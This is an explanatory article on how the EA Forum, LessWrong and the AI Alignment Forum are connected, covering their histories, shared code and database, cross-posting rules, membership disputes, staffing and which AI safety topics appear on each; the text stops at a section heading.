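# How the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are connected

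## The three forums and who runs them

The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are three discussion websites that host much of the public writing on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. People post essays and research notes, which other users vote on and debate in the comments. LessWrong is the oldest and began as a site about human reasoning. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. The Alignment Forum is much smaller and is for technical work on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend for them.

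Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Forum. A newcomer could mistake the three for one site, since they have looked alike for years and the same article can appear on two of them. Much of the resemblance comes from LessWrong's software, which was used to build the Alignment Forum once and the EA Forum twice.

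### LessWrong

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as its main authors. Yudkowsky founded the new site in early 2009, with his old blog posts as its first content. *About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009) introduced the site on 23 February, while the EA Forum's *LessWrong* wiki entry dates the founding to early March. The site's stated aim was "refining the art of human rationality". The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, backed the site, and a software company called Trike Apps hosted and maintained it. Its code was a fork of Reddit's, meaning a copy that a different team develops separately.

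That code included a voting system, in which readers' votes raise or lower the score, called karma, of posts, comments and users. On the first LessWrong, users needed 20 karma points to post in the main area and 2 to post in the discussion area, which was for less finished ideas. A vote on a post counted for ten points in the main area and one in the discussion area. Once a comment's score fell to −3, most readers saw it collapsed.

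The rebuilt forums give more weight to votes from users with more karma. In the version of the system that CEA set out in 2018, an ordinary vote was worth one point from a new user and two from a user with 1,000 karma. A "strong vote", cast by holding the button down, was worth between one and 16 points, with a user at 1,000 karma getting six. CEA reasoned that people who had already contributed a lot should have more say over what others see.

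Around 2013, Yudkowsky turned mostly to writing fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, another regular contributor to the first LessWrong, started a separate blog. By 2015, according to the EA Forum entry, activity on the site was a fraction of what it had been. It was revived by a user called Vaniver, who had taken on the job of organising improvements, and Oliver Habryka, who joined in 2017 and did most of the work from then on. They paid for the work with donations, including an $80,000 grant from CEA, which soon used the new software itself.

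*LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* set a date for the public trial and promised a vote among users with more than 1,000 karma on whether the new version would take over the lesswrong.com address. If they refused, the old site would probably become an archive. Vaniver (2017), in *LW 2.0 open beta live*, announced the opening on 20 September. The new version replaced the old one in March 2018. Its code is called ForumMagnum. According to the project description on ecosyste.ms' *Forum Magnum* page, the reason for the rewrite was that the old code, a fork of Reddit's, was hard to maintain.

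In 2021 the LessWrong team became Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs a conference campus and builds websites for other groups. Lightcone is funded largely by private donations, and at the start of 2026 it needed about $2 million to keep operating that year. LessWrong had about 4.2 million users and 22 million page views in 2025.

LessWrong's official subject is still rationality. *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, by the site's lead moderator, defines a more rational way of reasoning as one that tends to reach true beliefs and good decisions more often. The guide also has a section for readers who came for AI. One commenter found this description of the site a little off, because most of the posts new users will see are about AI. Anybody can open an account and submit a post, but the bar for a first post is high, and the moderators compare submitting one to applying to a university.

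### The EA Forum

The EA Forum opened at effective-altruism.com on 10 September 2014. *Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum*, posted on LessWrong shortly before, gave the day, and Carey confirmed it three weeks after the launch in *10 reasons to explore the new Effective Altruism Forum*. The year comes from the EA Forum's wiki entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*, which adds that the first articles came from a group blog that ran from 2012 to 2014.

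Trike Apps built this first version on LessWrong's old code, a fork of Reddit's. It was meant to improve discussion and coordination among effective altruists, largely by giving them features LessWrong users already had, such as karma, nested comments and a searchable archive. The announcement predicted that few people would want to discuss the technical side of AI on the new forum, and that those interested would use LessWrong instead. One commenter hoped the forum would not end up devoting 10% of its conversations to the risks of advanced AI and 1% to policy.

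The EA Forum had no institutional affiliation at first. Ryan Carey founded and managed it, and volunteers from a group called .impact, later Rethink Charity, maintained it. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) took charge in mid-2017, as its *Changes to the EA Forum* (2017) announced on 2 July. Older posts about how the forum works, such as a complaint or proposal from 2015, were therefore addressed to volunteers rather than to CEA.

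The software CEA inherited was near the end of its life, and Trike Apps was going to stop hosting it at the end of 2018. CEA replaced it with a fork of the new LessWrong code. On 18 October, *Open beta of the new EA Forum now available* (Wise, 2018) invited everyone to try the new site. On 8 November, *Welcome to the New Forum!* (Gertler, 2018) opened the finished version with the hope that it would become "the online hub for figuring out how to do good". The LessWrong team announced the launch to its own readers in *The new Effective Altruism forum just launched*. Replying to a question there, the EA Forum's lead developer confirmed that the two sites now worked the same way underneath and said that CEA had made "fairly minimal changes".

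CEA still runs the forum, with a much smaller team than it once had. Cheng (2026), who had led that team for about two years, left CEA and handed the forum to Toby Tremlett, announcing the change on 27 July. In the farewell post, *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Cheng estimated that the forum had the equivalent of a bit over 1.5 full-time staff in 2026. CEA had already cut that number from about five to about two during 2025, when its online team was focusing on growth.

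Anyone with an account can post, regardless of karma. A moderator checks each new user's first post before it can appear on the front page, mainly to keep out spam.

### The Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum also had a predecessor, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, ran it for highly technical discussion. The site was awkward to maintain and hard for newcomers to join. Its name tied it to one school of thought, agent foundations, when researchers with quite different approaches needed somewhere to talk to each other.

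MIRI's forum team and the LessWrong team spent several months discussing a successor forum built on LessWrong's new code, and opened it to invited testers in the summer of 2018. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* describes a need for "a semi-private forum", where specialists could hold a focused conversation while newcomers followed it and commented on LessWrong. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* wiki entry dates the announcement to 10 July 2018.

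The Alignment Forum fully launched on 29 October, ten days before the rebuilt EA Forum. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) called the site a new hub for technical alignment research and mainly emphasized helping people get started. Three series of introductory posts were to appear over the following weeks, at about one post a day. The LessWrong team also imported everything from MIRI's old forum, which it planned to close, and redirected the old addresses.

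Some LessWrong users disliked the arrangement. One complained under the beta announcement that the special marks on members' comments made status differences on the site even more explicit, and asked the developers to at least hide the marks. The Alignment Forum started with between 50 and 100 members, mostly researchers at places like MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and the team said that number would grow slowly. Only members can post there directly. Everyone else writes on LessWrong, and a member can promote a good post or comment so that it also appears on the Alignment Forum.

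The LessWrong team has run the Alignment Forum from the beginning, and so it is now in Lightcone's hands.

### Cross-posts, linkposts, code and databases

A linkpost gives forum readers a link to something published elsewhere, such as a report on an institute's website, often with a summary. A cross-post puts the full text on the forum itself. The word can also mean an article that appears in full on two forums, which is what people usually mean by cross-posting between LessWrong and the EA Forum. Each copy has its own comments, so an objection raised under one does not appear under the other.

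Habryka's launch post uses the word in a different sense when it describes Alignment Forum posts as "automatically cross-posted" to LessWrong, because those two sites display a single stored post. The difference between a site's codebase and its database helps explain why this is possible only between those two sites. The codebase is the program code that determines things like how voting works and what a page looks like. The database holds users' posts, comments, votes and accounts.

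Agreement voting is an example of shared code. The LessWrong team wrote a second kind of vote that lets readers mark agreement or disagreement with a comment without changing its karma. CEA then brought the feature to the EA Forum, which ran on the same software. No posts or accounts moved with the code, so a LessWrong user with 5,000 karma who joins the EA Forum needs a new account and starts from zero.

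LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a database, so the same account works on both sites, and a post published on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. If the author corrects the post, both sites show the correction because they use the same copy.

### How each pair is linked today

The link between LessWrong and the Alignment Forum has kept its basic form since 2018, but the EA Forum is moving off the software it shares with LessWrong. Etherington (2026), a developer on the EA Forum, announced on 29 June that CEA had begun to replace that software with its own codebase. According to *EA Forum Update*, the pages already moved carried a little over 80% of the site's traffic, and moving the rest would take another 12 to 18 months.

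| Pair | Database and accounts | Code | How a post gets across |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | One database, one set of accounts | One codebase, which Lightcone maintains | Alignment Forum posts appear on LessWrong automatically; members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum |
| LessWrong and the EA Forum | Separate | Common until recently; the EA Forum pages that CEA has not yet moved still use ForumMagnum | The author uses a built-in cross-posting tool, though one user reported that its login step failed after the 2026 move |
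| The EA Forum and the Alignment Forum | Separate | As for LessWrong and the EA Forum | By way of LessWrong |

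## LessWrong and the Alignment Forum: one database, two sites

The Alignment Forum shows only the posts and comments in the shared database that carry an Alignment Forum mark. All of these also appear on LessWrong, but most LessWrong content doesn't have the mark. Posts by Alignment Forum members get it automatically, and someone has to add it to other people's posts.

### How a post reaches each site

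Members can publish posts on the Alignment Forum without prior review. Each post also appears on LessWrong, whether or not the member wants it to, with a label showing that it belongs to both sites.

Suppose a PhD student who is not a member writes about the same topic. At first, the usual route was to publish on LessWrong and hope that someone would promote the post. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) explains that since August 2021 non-members can also submit posts on the Alignment Forum itself. The student's post goes up on LessWrong immediately, where anyone can discuss it and the student can still edit it. The team promises to accept or reject it for the Alignment Forum within three days. A notice that the AI Alignment Forum shows to non-members gives the same terms, including at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. The reviewers will probably accept the post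 if several members are already debating it on LessWrong. If they reject it, it stays on LessWrong.

Immediate publication probably works best for people who already have a record on LessWrong, since moderators there have to approve a newcomer's first post. Those moderators have become busier. Lightcone Infrastructure reported in a December 2025 fundraising appeal that new content had more than tripled, and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text.

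### Two karma scores and two comment sections

LessWrong shows two scores for an Alignment Forum post. The main one combines karma from both sites. The smaller one, marked with the Greek letter omega, counts only Alignment Forum karma, and it is the only score visible on the Alignment Forum. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* explains that the developers wanted the omega score to reflect what technical researchers thought of a post. A post that is popular with general readers can therefore have a high main score and a low omega score.

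Voting on the Alignment Forum does not require membership. Under the launch rules, a LessWrong user can start earning Alignment Forum karma and voting with it as soon as a member or moderator promotes anything they wrote. They still cannot post there without review.

Anyone with a LessWrong account can comment on the LessWrong version of a post. Only members can comment directly on the Alignment Forum, although since 2021 others have been able to submit comments there for review. A non-member's LessWrong comment also appears on the Alignment Forum if a member promotes it or, under the rules a moderator described in 2019, replies to it on the Alignment Forum. Anyone whose post has been promoted can answer comments on it.

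As a result, a reader on the Alignment Forum may see only part of a discussion and miss a good objection from an outsider that appears only on LessWrong. During the beta test, one user asked whether Alignment Forum authors would mostly ignore the LessWrong comments. A developer replied that the authors had asked for those comments to be easier to find.

### The members and their tastes

The team estimated at launch that there were 50 to 100 members, and still gave that figure in 2021. The estimate is too old and rough to show how many there are now. By August 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, so most contributors cannot have been members.

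The AI Alignment Forum's launch FAQ (2018) reported a survey of 34 people invited to the beta test. They imagined seeing one post a day and rated how often they wanted each kind, from 1 (once a year) through 4 (once every week or two) to 5 (a third of all posts). Theory-oriented alignment research averaged 4.4, machine-learning work of the kind done at OpenAI and DeepMind 4.2, and informal discussion of research methods 4.1. Typical forecasting of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, averaged 2.2, or roughly one post every three or four months.

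The respondents' predictions of how much they would write added up to 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day. The 2021 totals average nearly two posts and about nine comments a day since the launch, though they may include material imported from MIRI's older forum, and many more than 34 people were writing by then.

Membership was hard to get from the start. At the launch, Habryka described a system that would recommend people to the moderators if members often promoted their work and voted for it. A job in alignment research was not enough. By 2021 the team was likely to offer membership only when several existing members were excited about someone's work. According to a reply quoted in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), the application form included the warning "We accept very few new members". An administrator once approved three or four people from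 a pile of old applications, and mentioned that attending certain events could also lead to membership.

### Complaints about finding and promoting posts

MIRI's Agent Foundations Forum, which the EA Forum's wiki dates to around 2015, was losing authors to the new LessWrong before the Alignment Forum replaced it. One user of the older forum found LessWrong unusable for keeping up with the field because it had no way to show only alignment posts. This user caught up on other people's work during occasional breaks, and now had to comb through a long list of posts on other subjects to find it.

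The user had also hoped that the older forum would eventually draw in researchers from outside MIRI's circle, and saw the move to LessWrong as a step in the opposite direction. Others disagreed. One had stayed away from the older forum because it seemed to be for "pages of equations", and another wanted everybody on LessWrong so that people with different backgrounds would mix.

The Alignment Forum solved the practical problem by acting as a filter, and that filter has become more useful as LessWrong has grown. LessWrong had 748 new posts in November 2025, though nearly 30% came from people in a daily writing programme that Lightcone ran that month.

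The filter depends on somebody promoting the right posts, and in 2019 a LessWrong user complained that this looked haphazard. Only one of the user's posts, a comparison of decision theories, had reached the Alignment Forum, while others that seemed more relevant had not. The user asked for an explanation of how promotion worked or more control over it. Failing that, the user suggested that the team remove everything of theirs from the Alignment Forum, so that their profile there would not mislead visitors.

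In reply, a team member listed eight people who could move non-members' posts to the Alignment Forum. Other members could suggest posts, and Vaniver, who had helped to revive LessWrong, usually handled the suggestions and had the final say. This was stricter than the launch announcement, which had promised that any member could promote a post. By 2021 the team was again saying that every member could. The team member thought missing posts had more likely been overlooked than rejected. One person who could move posts admitted to doing so "pretty haphazardly", and could not remember ever promoting a post they hadn't known about before it was published.

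### The 2021 dispute over membership

A PhD student working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, wrote *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student had applied for membership three times and heard nothing. A co-author who was already a member then published their review of interpretability research on the Alignment Forum, where the student could not answer comments despite being listed as an author.

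The student also worried that other academics might take AI safety less seriously if they learned that outsiders could join its research forum only through a website about rationality. LessWrong's association with Scott Alexander, by then a controversial figure, made this worse.

The manager of the LessWrong team apologised and promised to fix the bug that stopped co-authors from replying. The manager argued that members were more like curators than authors, since they could promote other people's work and most people with posts on the Alignment Forum were not members. Almost all the researchers the team consulted before the launch had said they would not take part in an open forum, because most open forums were so poor. Tying the site to LessWrong helped it get enough regular users, which earlier alignment forums had usually failed to do. The manager accepted that the association with LessWrong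 carried some risk to the field's reputation, but thought it was a risk worth taking.

Some of the disagreement was about the word "closed". The manager was comparing the Alignment Forum with academic journals, where outsiders usually cannot comment, whereas anyone could join in on LessWrong and get a reply. The student wanted to take part directly, without waiting and hoping for promotion, and had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there.

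This seems to me a fair complaint about the process, whatever one thinks of the high bar.

The student learned of the refusal only because the co-author asked a moderator, who also said that nobody was in charge of promotions. The manager confirmed that the student did not yet meet the bar, but admitted to a possible blind spot around interpretability. The manager expected to "feel really silly" about the decision if the team's view of that work changed.

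The student asked the team to give reasons whenever it declined to promote something. The manager estimated that explaining every decision would take two or three full-time people, and disliked ordinary submission queues because authors get no readers or feedback while they wait. The manager later suggested a compromise in which the team would publish the submission on LessWrong immediately, decide within three working days, and give a one-sentence reason if it rejected the submission. The team introduced nearly the same system that August. This made it easier for outsiders to submit work, but membership remained as selective as before.

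### Researchers with other views

Some people who could post freely felt discouraged too. Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, wrote one of the three series that launched the Alignment Forum and was among the eight people who could move posts. In an early discussion about what kept researchers from taking part, Shah said the audience mostly shared assumptions close to MIRI's. These included a focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which score each outcome by how desirable it is, and a preference for precision over methods that tolerate errors.

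Shah looked at about 20 recent posts and, leaving out newsletters and one retrospective, put all of them in this camp. The chapter of Shah's series that best expressed a different view had received fewer votes than most of the other chapters. This was one person's classification of a small sample, and Shah never defined the viewpoint exactly. The result still contrasts with the survey, in which the invited users wanted machine-learning work almost as often as theory.

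Shah did not ask for a separate forum. People with similar views were already talking elsewhere, and Shah planned to keep posting. The other person in the discussion would have liked those conversations to happen online so that students and independent researchers could follow them.

Later surveys by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, found that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had helped many people's careers in the field. About 200 people responded in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. Eli Rose, a grantmaker there, pointed out that the method captured negative effects poorly, partly because it selected people who had benefited.

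### The 2023 remark about closing the site

In 2023 a LessWrong user questioned the automatic posting. The user argued that if LessWrong expected contributors to know the Sequences, Yudkowsky's early essays on reasoning, the same expectation would apply to someone who only wanted to publish interpretability research on the Alignment Forum.

A member of the LessWrong team replied that nearly everyone in alignment had read those essays when the Alignment Forum began. The field was now much bigger, and the team member wished people in it had another forum, which would leave LessWrong freer to shape its own culture. Changes were likely in the coming months. The team might rename the Alignment Forum, start a broader forum that could be more independent, or shut the site down and let others replace it.

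The team member added that the Alignment Forum was never intended as the central place for all alignment discussion. That claim is hard to reconcile with the launch FAQ, in which the team wrote of "a single online hub" where researchers could discuss all ideas in the field.

More than two years later, the Alignment Forum still had its old name. Lightcone Infrastructure listed the forum among its projects in December 2025, and its plans for 2026 did not include a broader alignment forum.

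Lightcone also judged that the Alignment Forum had largely achieved its original goal of making the field's core ideas available to people who did not know the leading researchers. It estimated that learning enough from public material to contribute took more than 200 hours in 2017, if it was possible at all, and 20 to 30 hours by 2020. Lightcone repeated this estimate while asking for donations. Shah gave a more modest assessment in 2020, saying that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

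The shared database also means the two sites depend on the same funding. Lightcone expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026, and promised in that case to find a good home for LessWrong's content, which includes everything on the Alignment Forum.

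## The EA Forum and LessWrong: shared software and cross-posting

The EA Forum adopted LessWrong's code in 2018, and in 2022 the two sites gained a tool that publishes the same article on both. The EA Forum has never shared posts or accounts with LessWrong in the way the Alignment Forum does.

### The 2018 fork

CEA rebuilt the EA Forum on a fork of LessWrong's new code but kept the forum's data separate. *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* said CEA would carry over the old forum's posts, accounts and karma. One user asked whether EA Forum posts could also appear on LessWrong, as Alignment Forum posts do. A member of the project replied that this only worked for sites that shared a database. CEA saw the EA Forum as separate from LessWrong and wanted to be free to give it a different karma system or home page later.

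A commenter pointed out that because the two sites used the same system, a weakness in its design would hurt both. The project member had thought of the close link mainly as a way to reduce technical risk, but agreed that the risk of a shared weakness was a good reason to let the sites differ. In the short term, though, CEA wanted to change as little as possible while it moved everything from the old server. The sites looked so similar that one user, commenting on *What's changing with the new Forum*, called them "almost indistinguishable" once the logo had scrolled out of view.

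Keeping a fork up to date took a lot of work. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Meet the team behind the EA Forum* (2019), JP Addison was basically the only developer on the EA Forum, while LessWrong had between 2.5 and 3.5, depending on how one counted. The LessWrong team wrote most of the code, including most new changes, and Addison then brought it into the EA Forum. Wherever CEA had altered its own copy, he had to reconcile the two versions again with each update. CEA therefore preferred changes that LessWrong would also find useful, because the LessWrong team would then build on them.

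This division of labour lasted for at least another year. In *Forum update new features December 2020*, CEA described its tech team as "JP, plus the LessWrong developers".

### One codebase from 2021

In 2021 the two teams replaced the fork with a single codebase, which they named ForumMagnum. A LessWrong developer later compared it to an engine shared by two carmakers. Nobody was employed to work on ForumMagnum itself, only on LessWrong or the EA Forum.

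A setting determines which site the software runs. Most page components are the same on both sites, but some behave differently depending on the setting, and each site has its own version of the home page. According to ForumMagnum's GitHub project page, developers added their work to one main version of the code. Each site also had its own release branch, which held the version visitors used, and a change went live when someone merged the main version into that branch.

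If a LessWrong developer redesigned the comment box, the new box would appear on the EA Forum the next time CEA updated its release branch, unless the developer had "forum-gated" the change, meaning restricted it to one site. With the change gated to LessWrong, the EA Forum would still receive the new code but keep showing the old box.

CEA was also hiring, and its online team grew to eight people for about six months in 2023. In the comments on Rockwell's *Forum + LW relationship* (2023), RobertM, a LessWrong developer, wrote that the LessWrong team had historically done most of the development. But by January 2023, the EA Forum team was larger and was very likely producing more code too.

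Each forum has adopted features from the other. Agreement votes, for example, came from LessWrong. CEA had planned to test them by asking authors to opt in, but the trial went slowly. After seeing the results on LessWrong, CEA turned them on for all new comment threads, about two months after LessWrong had.

LessWrong had created a place for rough thoughts, called shortform, but its developers felt that it was too hidden to attract much discussion. CEA put these posts on the EA Forum's home page under the name "quick takes", and LessWrong later copied this. One LessWrong developer had the impression that the change led to a substantial amount of good discussion that would not otherwise have happened. Cheng (2024), in *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes*, saw LessWrong's adoption of the idea as further evidence of its value.

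### LessWrong's influence through the code

A user who wrote for both sites said in Rockwell's thread that the EA Forum got a "huge benefit" from its software, but felt a little uneasy that the team in charge of LessWrong was making it. The user suspected, but had no examples, that decisions that were good for LessWrong and not so good for the EA Forum might end up there by default. RobertM's comment about the size of the teams was a reply to this user.

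The worry is reasonable, because a code change reached both sites unless somebody restricted it. Vote notifications are one small example. By default, LessWrong notifies users about votes on their writing once a day, so that they don't keep checking the site. The EA Forum had the same default until early 2025, when CEA switched to immediate notifications. Cheng wrote in *All of Sarah Cheng's Comments + Replies* that both forums had been far on the side of respecting users' time. The drawback for the EA Forum was that a newcomer could write a good comment, hear nothing about the upvotes and not come back. Several people who had stopped using the forum said they had forgotten it existed.

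CEA kept a setting it later decided was wrong for its users, but it could change that setting without leaving the shared code. It has also copied LessWrong on purpose. In mid-2025 the EA Forum's moderators replaced their automatic rate limits with LessWrong's, partly because more new users were posting a lot of low-quality AI-generated text. The new limits restrict how often people can post if they have low karma or many readers have recently downvoted them. One user worried that a small group could silence unpopular views by strongly downvoting them, and Cheng promised to consider this when reviewing the limits.

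While CEA had a single developer, the benefits of sharing code were probably much larger than any harm of this kind, because one person could not have built and maintained a comparable site. The case for sharing weakened once CEA had a bigger team with its own plans. Even then, features in the shared code were not always ready to use. For example, LessWrong has a feature for rejecting posts, but CEA would have needed an engineer to adapt it for the EA Forum. Cheng was still arguing that CEA should adapt it in *Moving on from the EA Forum*, published in July 2026.

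### The split of 2025 and 2026

LessWrong moved first, in 2025, when Lightcone converted the site's code to Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites, and switched its hosting from Amazon's servers to the hosting company Vercel.

Habryka explained why in the comments on *LessWrong is migrating hosting providers (report bugs!)*. Releasing a new version of the site often took more than 20 minutes, and undoing a faulty one took another 20, so several problems that might have taken the site down for five minutes had taken it down for about an hour. Lightcone also already used Next.js for its other web projects and wanted newer features that were hard to use without it.

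A colleague added that AI systems were much better at helping with Next.js than with LessWrong's unusual mixture of methods. That mixture also made work harder for Lightcone's staff, who moved between projects and kept finding that the standard way of doing something had changed. But one developer thought the conversion was a mistake at the beginning, and still thought so after working on it.

CEA's old code had similar problems. In *EA Forum Update*, Etherington wrote that new features and bug fixes were slow, hosting was expensive, and server crashes often took a long time to fix. LessWrong had converted its existing code with some extremely large AI-generated changes, which Etherington thought had worked well. CEA decided to write a new codebase instead because it thought the same solution would not suit the EA Forum. Etherington mentioned the sites' different requirements and plans without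 giving details. CEA also chose Next.js, so the sites are moving to the same framework even though their code is becoming less similar.

CEA is replacing the old site page by page. The first release covered the home page, post pages, and a few simpler pages, which together receive most of the traffic. Etherington estimated that CEA would finish the rest in the second half of 2027. Until then, the EA Forum is running on two codebases.

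One user asked why the forum needed its own code when thousands of ready-made forum packages existed. Another answered that those packages were generic and had nothing like the EA Forum's combination of agreement votes, polls, a user map and a wiki. A third was at first suspicious of a complete rewrite, which programmers often start and regret, but decided that AI tools had probably made it more sensible.

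Etherington estimates that the new code will eventually save between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars a year on hosting. Even the higher figure is small compared with what CEA pays the people who run the forum. The new code should also take less of their time, which is a stronger argument for it because CEA had less than one full-time engineer on the forum when the move began.

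### Staffing and the cheaper options

CEA's online team had six people in October 2024 and a budget of nearly $1.6 million a year. Cheng estimated that about $960,000 of this was for staff, who spent most of their time on the forum. By the following June, the forum had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff and cost about $600,000 a year, according to *EA Forum update (June 2025)*. Engineering accounted for 1 of the 2.5, content for 0.75, and management and design for the rest.

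The cuts continued into 2026, and Cheng warned that staffing might fall further if CEA did not replace the hours Cheng had been working.

The main reason was a change of priorities. Cheng thought the forum most needed a steady supply of good writing from a small group of strong contributors, but this did not fit well with CEA's goals, and the team worked mainly on growth. Technical work had also helped the forum less than Cheng expected. Engagement was falling, and even improvements that had seemed certain to help barely affected it.

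In May 2025 Cheng described three cheaper ways to run the forum. The team had discussed them as an exercise and did not change its strategy as a result.

The mildest option was to stop building new features and only fix what broke. Cheng considered this plausible because the team had so little capacity. The risk was that good writers would leave for Substack, the newsletter platform, if the forum fell too far behind.

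CEA could also turn the forum into a bulletin board, where organisations posted news and nobody expected much discussion. Staff would stop running events, improving moderation and answering users' requests. Cheng feared that the strongest contributors would leave, and that holding organisations in the movement to account would become much harder.

The third possibility was to close the site and send its users to the effective altruism section of Reddit. This might be the cheapest option, since CEA would no longer pay for servers or engineers, but CEA would lose agreement votes, control over the site's future, and data that helps it estimate the size of the movement. Cheng thought that closure and the bulletin board both risked losing a great deal to save about three salaries, and called them very unlikely.

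Lizka, who had previously worked on the forum's content at CEA, thought either would be a serious mistake, and that even a temporary pause could come close to killing the forum because people probably wouldn't come back. Lizka also argued that if CEA could no longer commit to looking after the forum, it should start handing it over to someone else. Cheng agreed in principle, but did not think anyone at CEA wanted to close the site or reduce moderation.

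CEA has since chosen something close to the first option on staffing, but it is spending much of its remaining engineering time on the new codebase. This makes sense if the rewrite reduces maintenance, though for the next year or so a very small team has to both maintain the old code and write its replacement.

### How cross-posting works

In 2018 a user asked whether people could cross-post from the new EA Forum to LessWrong. Someone replied, under *What's changing with the new Forum*, that they could make linkposts. This person thought a one-click tool was plausible at some point, but that the comments would probably always stay separate because the two forums were likely to have different topics, standards and moderation rules.

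For the next few years, authors who wanted the full text on both sites copied it by hand. They published the article on one forum, pasted it into the other, and went back to edit at least one version so that the two linked to each other. One user who had done this many times found it annoying and easy to get wrong.

The cross-posting tool was introduced in 2022. An author logged in on both sites can cross-post from the options menu while editing a post, even one that is already public. Later changes to the original also appear in the copy, so the author doesn't have to update each version separately, as they would after copying a post by hand.

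Readers see the full article on whichever forum they use, with that forum's comments and a prompt to visit the discussion on the other. Some users find the prompt the most valuable part of the tool. One said in Rockwell's thread that copying and pasting was not much trouble, but that it was nice to know when there were more comments to read elsewhere.

The same user wanted to know how much the tool had increased cross-posting, and what kinds of post people were now more likely to put on both sites. The forum team could have worked this out from its records, but neither team seems to have published a count. Another user had the impression at the time that there were not many cross-posts.

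### The 100-karma rule

At first, anyone with accounts on both sites could use the tool. A LessWrong moderator, jimrandomh, recalled that a number of early cross-posts from the EA Forum got little karma and seemed to be making LessWrong worse. The team then required 100 karma on LessWrong to use it, reasoning that authors with some karma there probably knew the site's culture and weren't just trying to get as many readers as possible. The moderator did not think cross-posts from the EA Forum had been a problem since.

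LessWrong staff have described the karma requirement for cross-posting in two ways. The moderator jimrandomh said authors needed 100 karma on the site they were sending the post to, and believed this applied in both directions. RobertM said they needed 100 karma on both sites to cross-post in either direction.

The forums' help pages give different karma requirements for cross-posting. CEA's instructions mention only karma on the destination site. As of March 2026, LessWrong's guide to its editor required at least 100 karma on each site, and authors also had to accept the EA Forum's terms of use.

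If an author has 500 karma on the EA Forum and 40 on LessWrong, the tool should block a cross-post from the EA Forum to LessWrong under either version of the rule, because 40 is too low for the destination. The versions differ if the author starts on LessWrong. The destination rule would allow the cross-post to the EA Forum, where the author has enough karma, while the stricter rule would still block it because the author has only 40 karma on LessWrong.

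The stricter rule seems more likely to apply. RobertM specifically said that the direction made no difference, which matches the LessWrong guide, although any user can edit that guide. Under either rule, Ana can copy the post by hand.

The tool has not always made the requirement clear. One user in Rockwell's thread had never managed to cross-post and only realised from the discussion that a lack of karma was probably the reason.

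### Faults since the sites began to separate

The tool depends on two sites that different teams are now rebuilding, and it has had problems after both moves. In autumn 2025 Cheng warned that cross-posting from the EA Forum to LessWrong was unreliable because of changes to LessWrong's infrastructure. The two teams were working on it, but LessWrong's team had more urgent problems, and Cheng suggested posting manually in the meantime.

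The next fault appeared after the EA Forum's own move. On 3 August 2026, a user trying to send a post to LessWrong clicked the login button and got an error message in two browsers. The user asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model, to investigate. It concluded that the EA Forum's new software was intercepting the login request, which only the old software could handle. The request worked when the model added a setting that sent it to the old software. The model suggested adding cross-posting to the list of requests that always go there.

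Etherington had fixed several other bugs within about a day of users reporting them under *EA Forum Update*. By 14 November, nobody from CEA had replied to the report about the login problem or confirmed a fix in that discussion, though CEA may have fixed it without saying so there.

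## Which AI safety work appears where, and the dispute over separation

Technical posts get little attention on the EA Forum, but AI governance is one of the biggest subjects on LessWrong. This supports only part of the common view that technical alignment work appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and governance, strategy, careers and funding on the EA Forum. The evidence is partial, since nobody seems to have published a recent count of topics across all three.

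### What people posted and upvoted in 2026

A rough check is to take each forum's 50 highest-scoring posts of 2026, as ranked that spring, and classify the April posts by their titles.

LessWrong's list had 17 posts from April. Three were about AI policy or campaigning: Yudkowsky's case that only law can prevent extinction, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI to prevent it with $50 million a year, and an update on Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Two were about how AI models behave, including one in which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt called current models "pretty misaligned". Yudkowsky's post had 700 points and Greenblatt's 670, which suggests readers were about equally interested in the two subjects.

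The EA Forum's list had 13 posts from April. Three were about AI, none of them technical. One said that AI safety had a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers, another said that the movement was unprepared for Anthropic's stock market listing, and the third said that "the AI people" had been right a lot. April is an awkward month for this comparison because several of the other ten posts were April Fools' jokes.

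A ranking by votes also leaves out posts that readers ignored. Of 50 consecutive posts published on the EA Forum between 30 January and 4 February 2026, about 24 were about AI, judging again by their titles. Seven of those were part of an event on the philosopher Toby Ord's essays about AI scaling, so an ordinary week would probably have had fewer. One post reported results on inoculation prompting, a technique for training models, and had only four points months later. Ord's essays, which discuss technical trends but also their implications for policy and forecasting, got between 23 and 82 points. So technical work does appear on the EA Forum, but it doesn't get many votes.

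At least three authors appear on both lists of 50: Jeff Kaufman, Marcus Abramovitch and the blogger Ozy Brennan. Kaufman and Abramovitch each had the same article on both lists, neither about AI safety. This small overlap among the most popular writers doesn't show how many people read both sites.

### The complaint that LessWrong neglects governance

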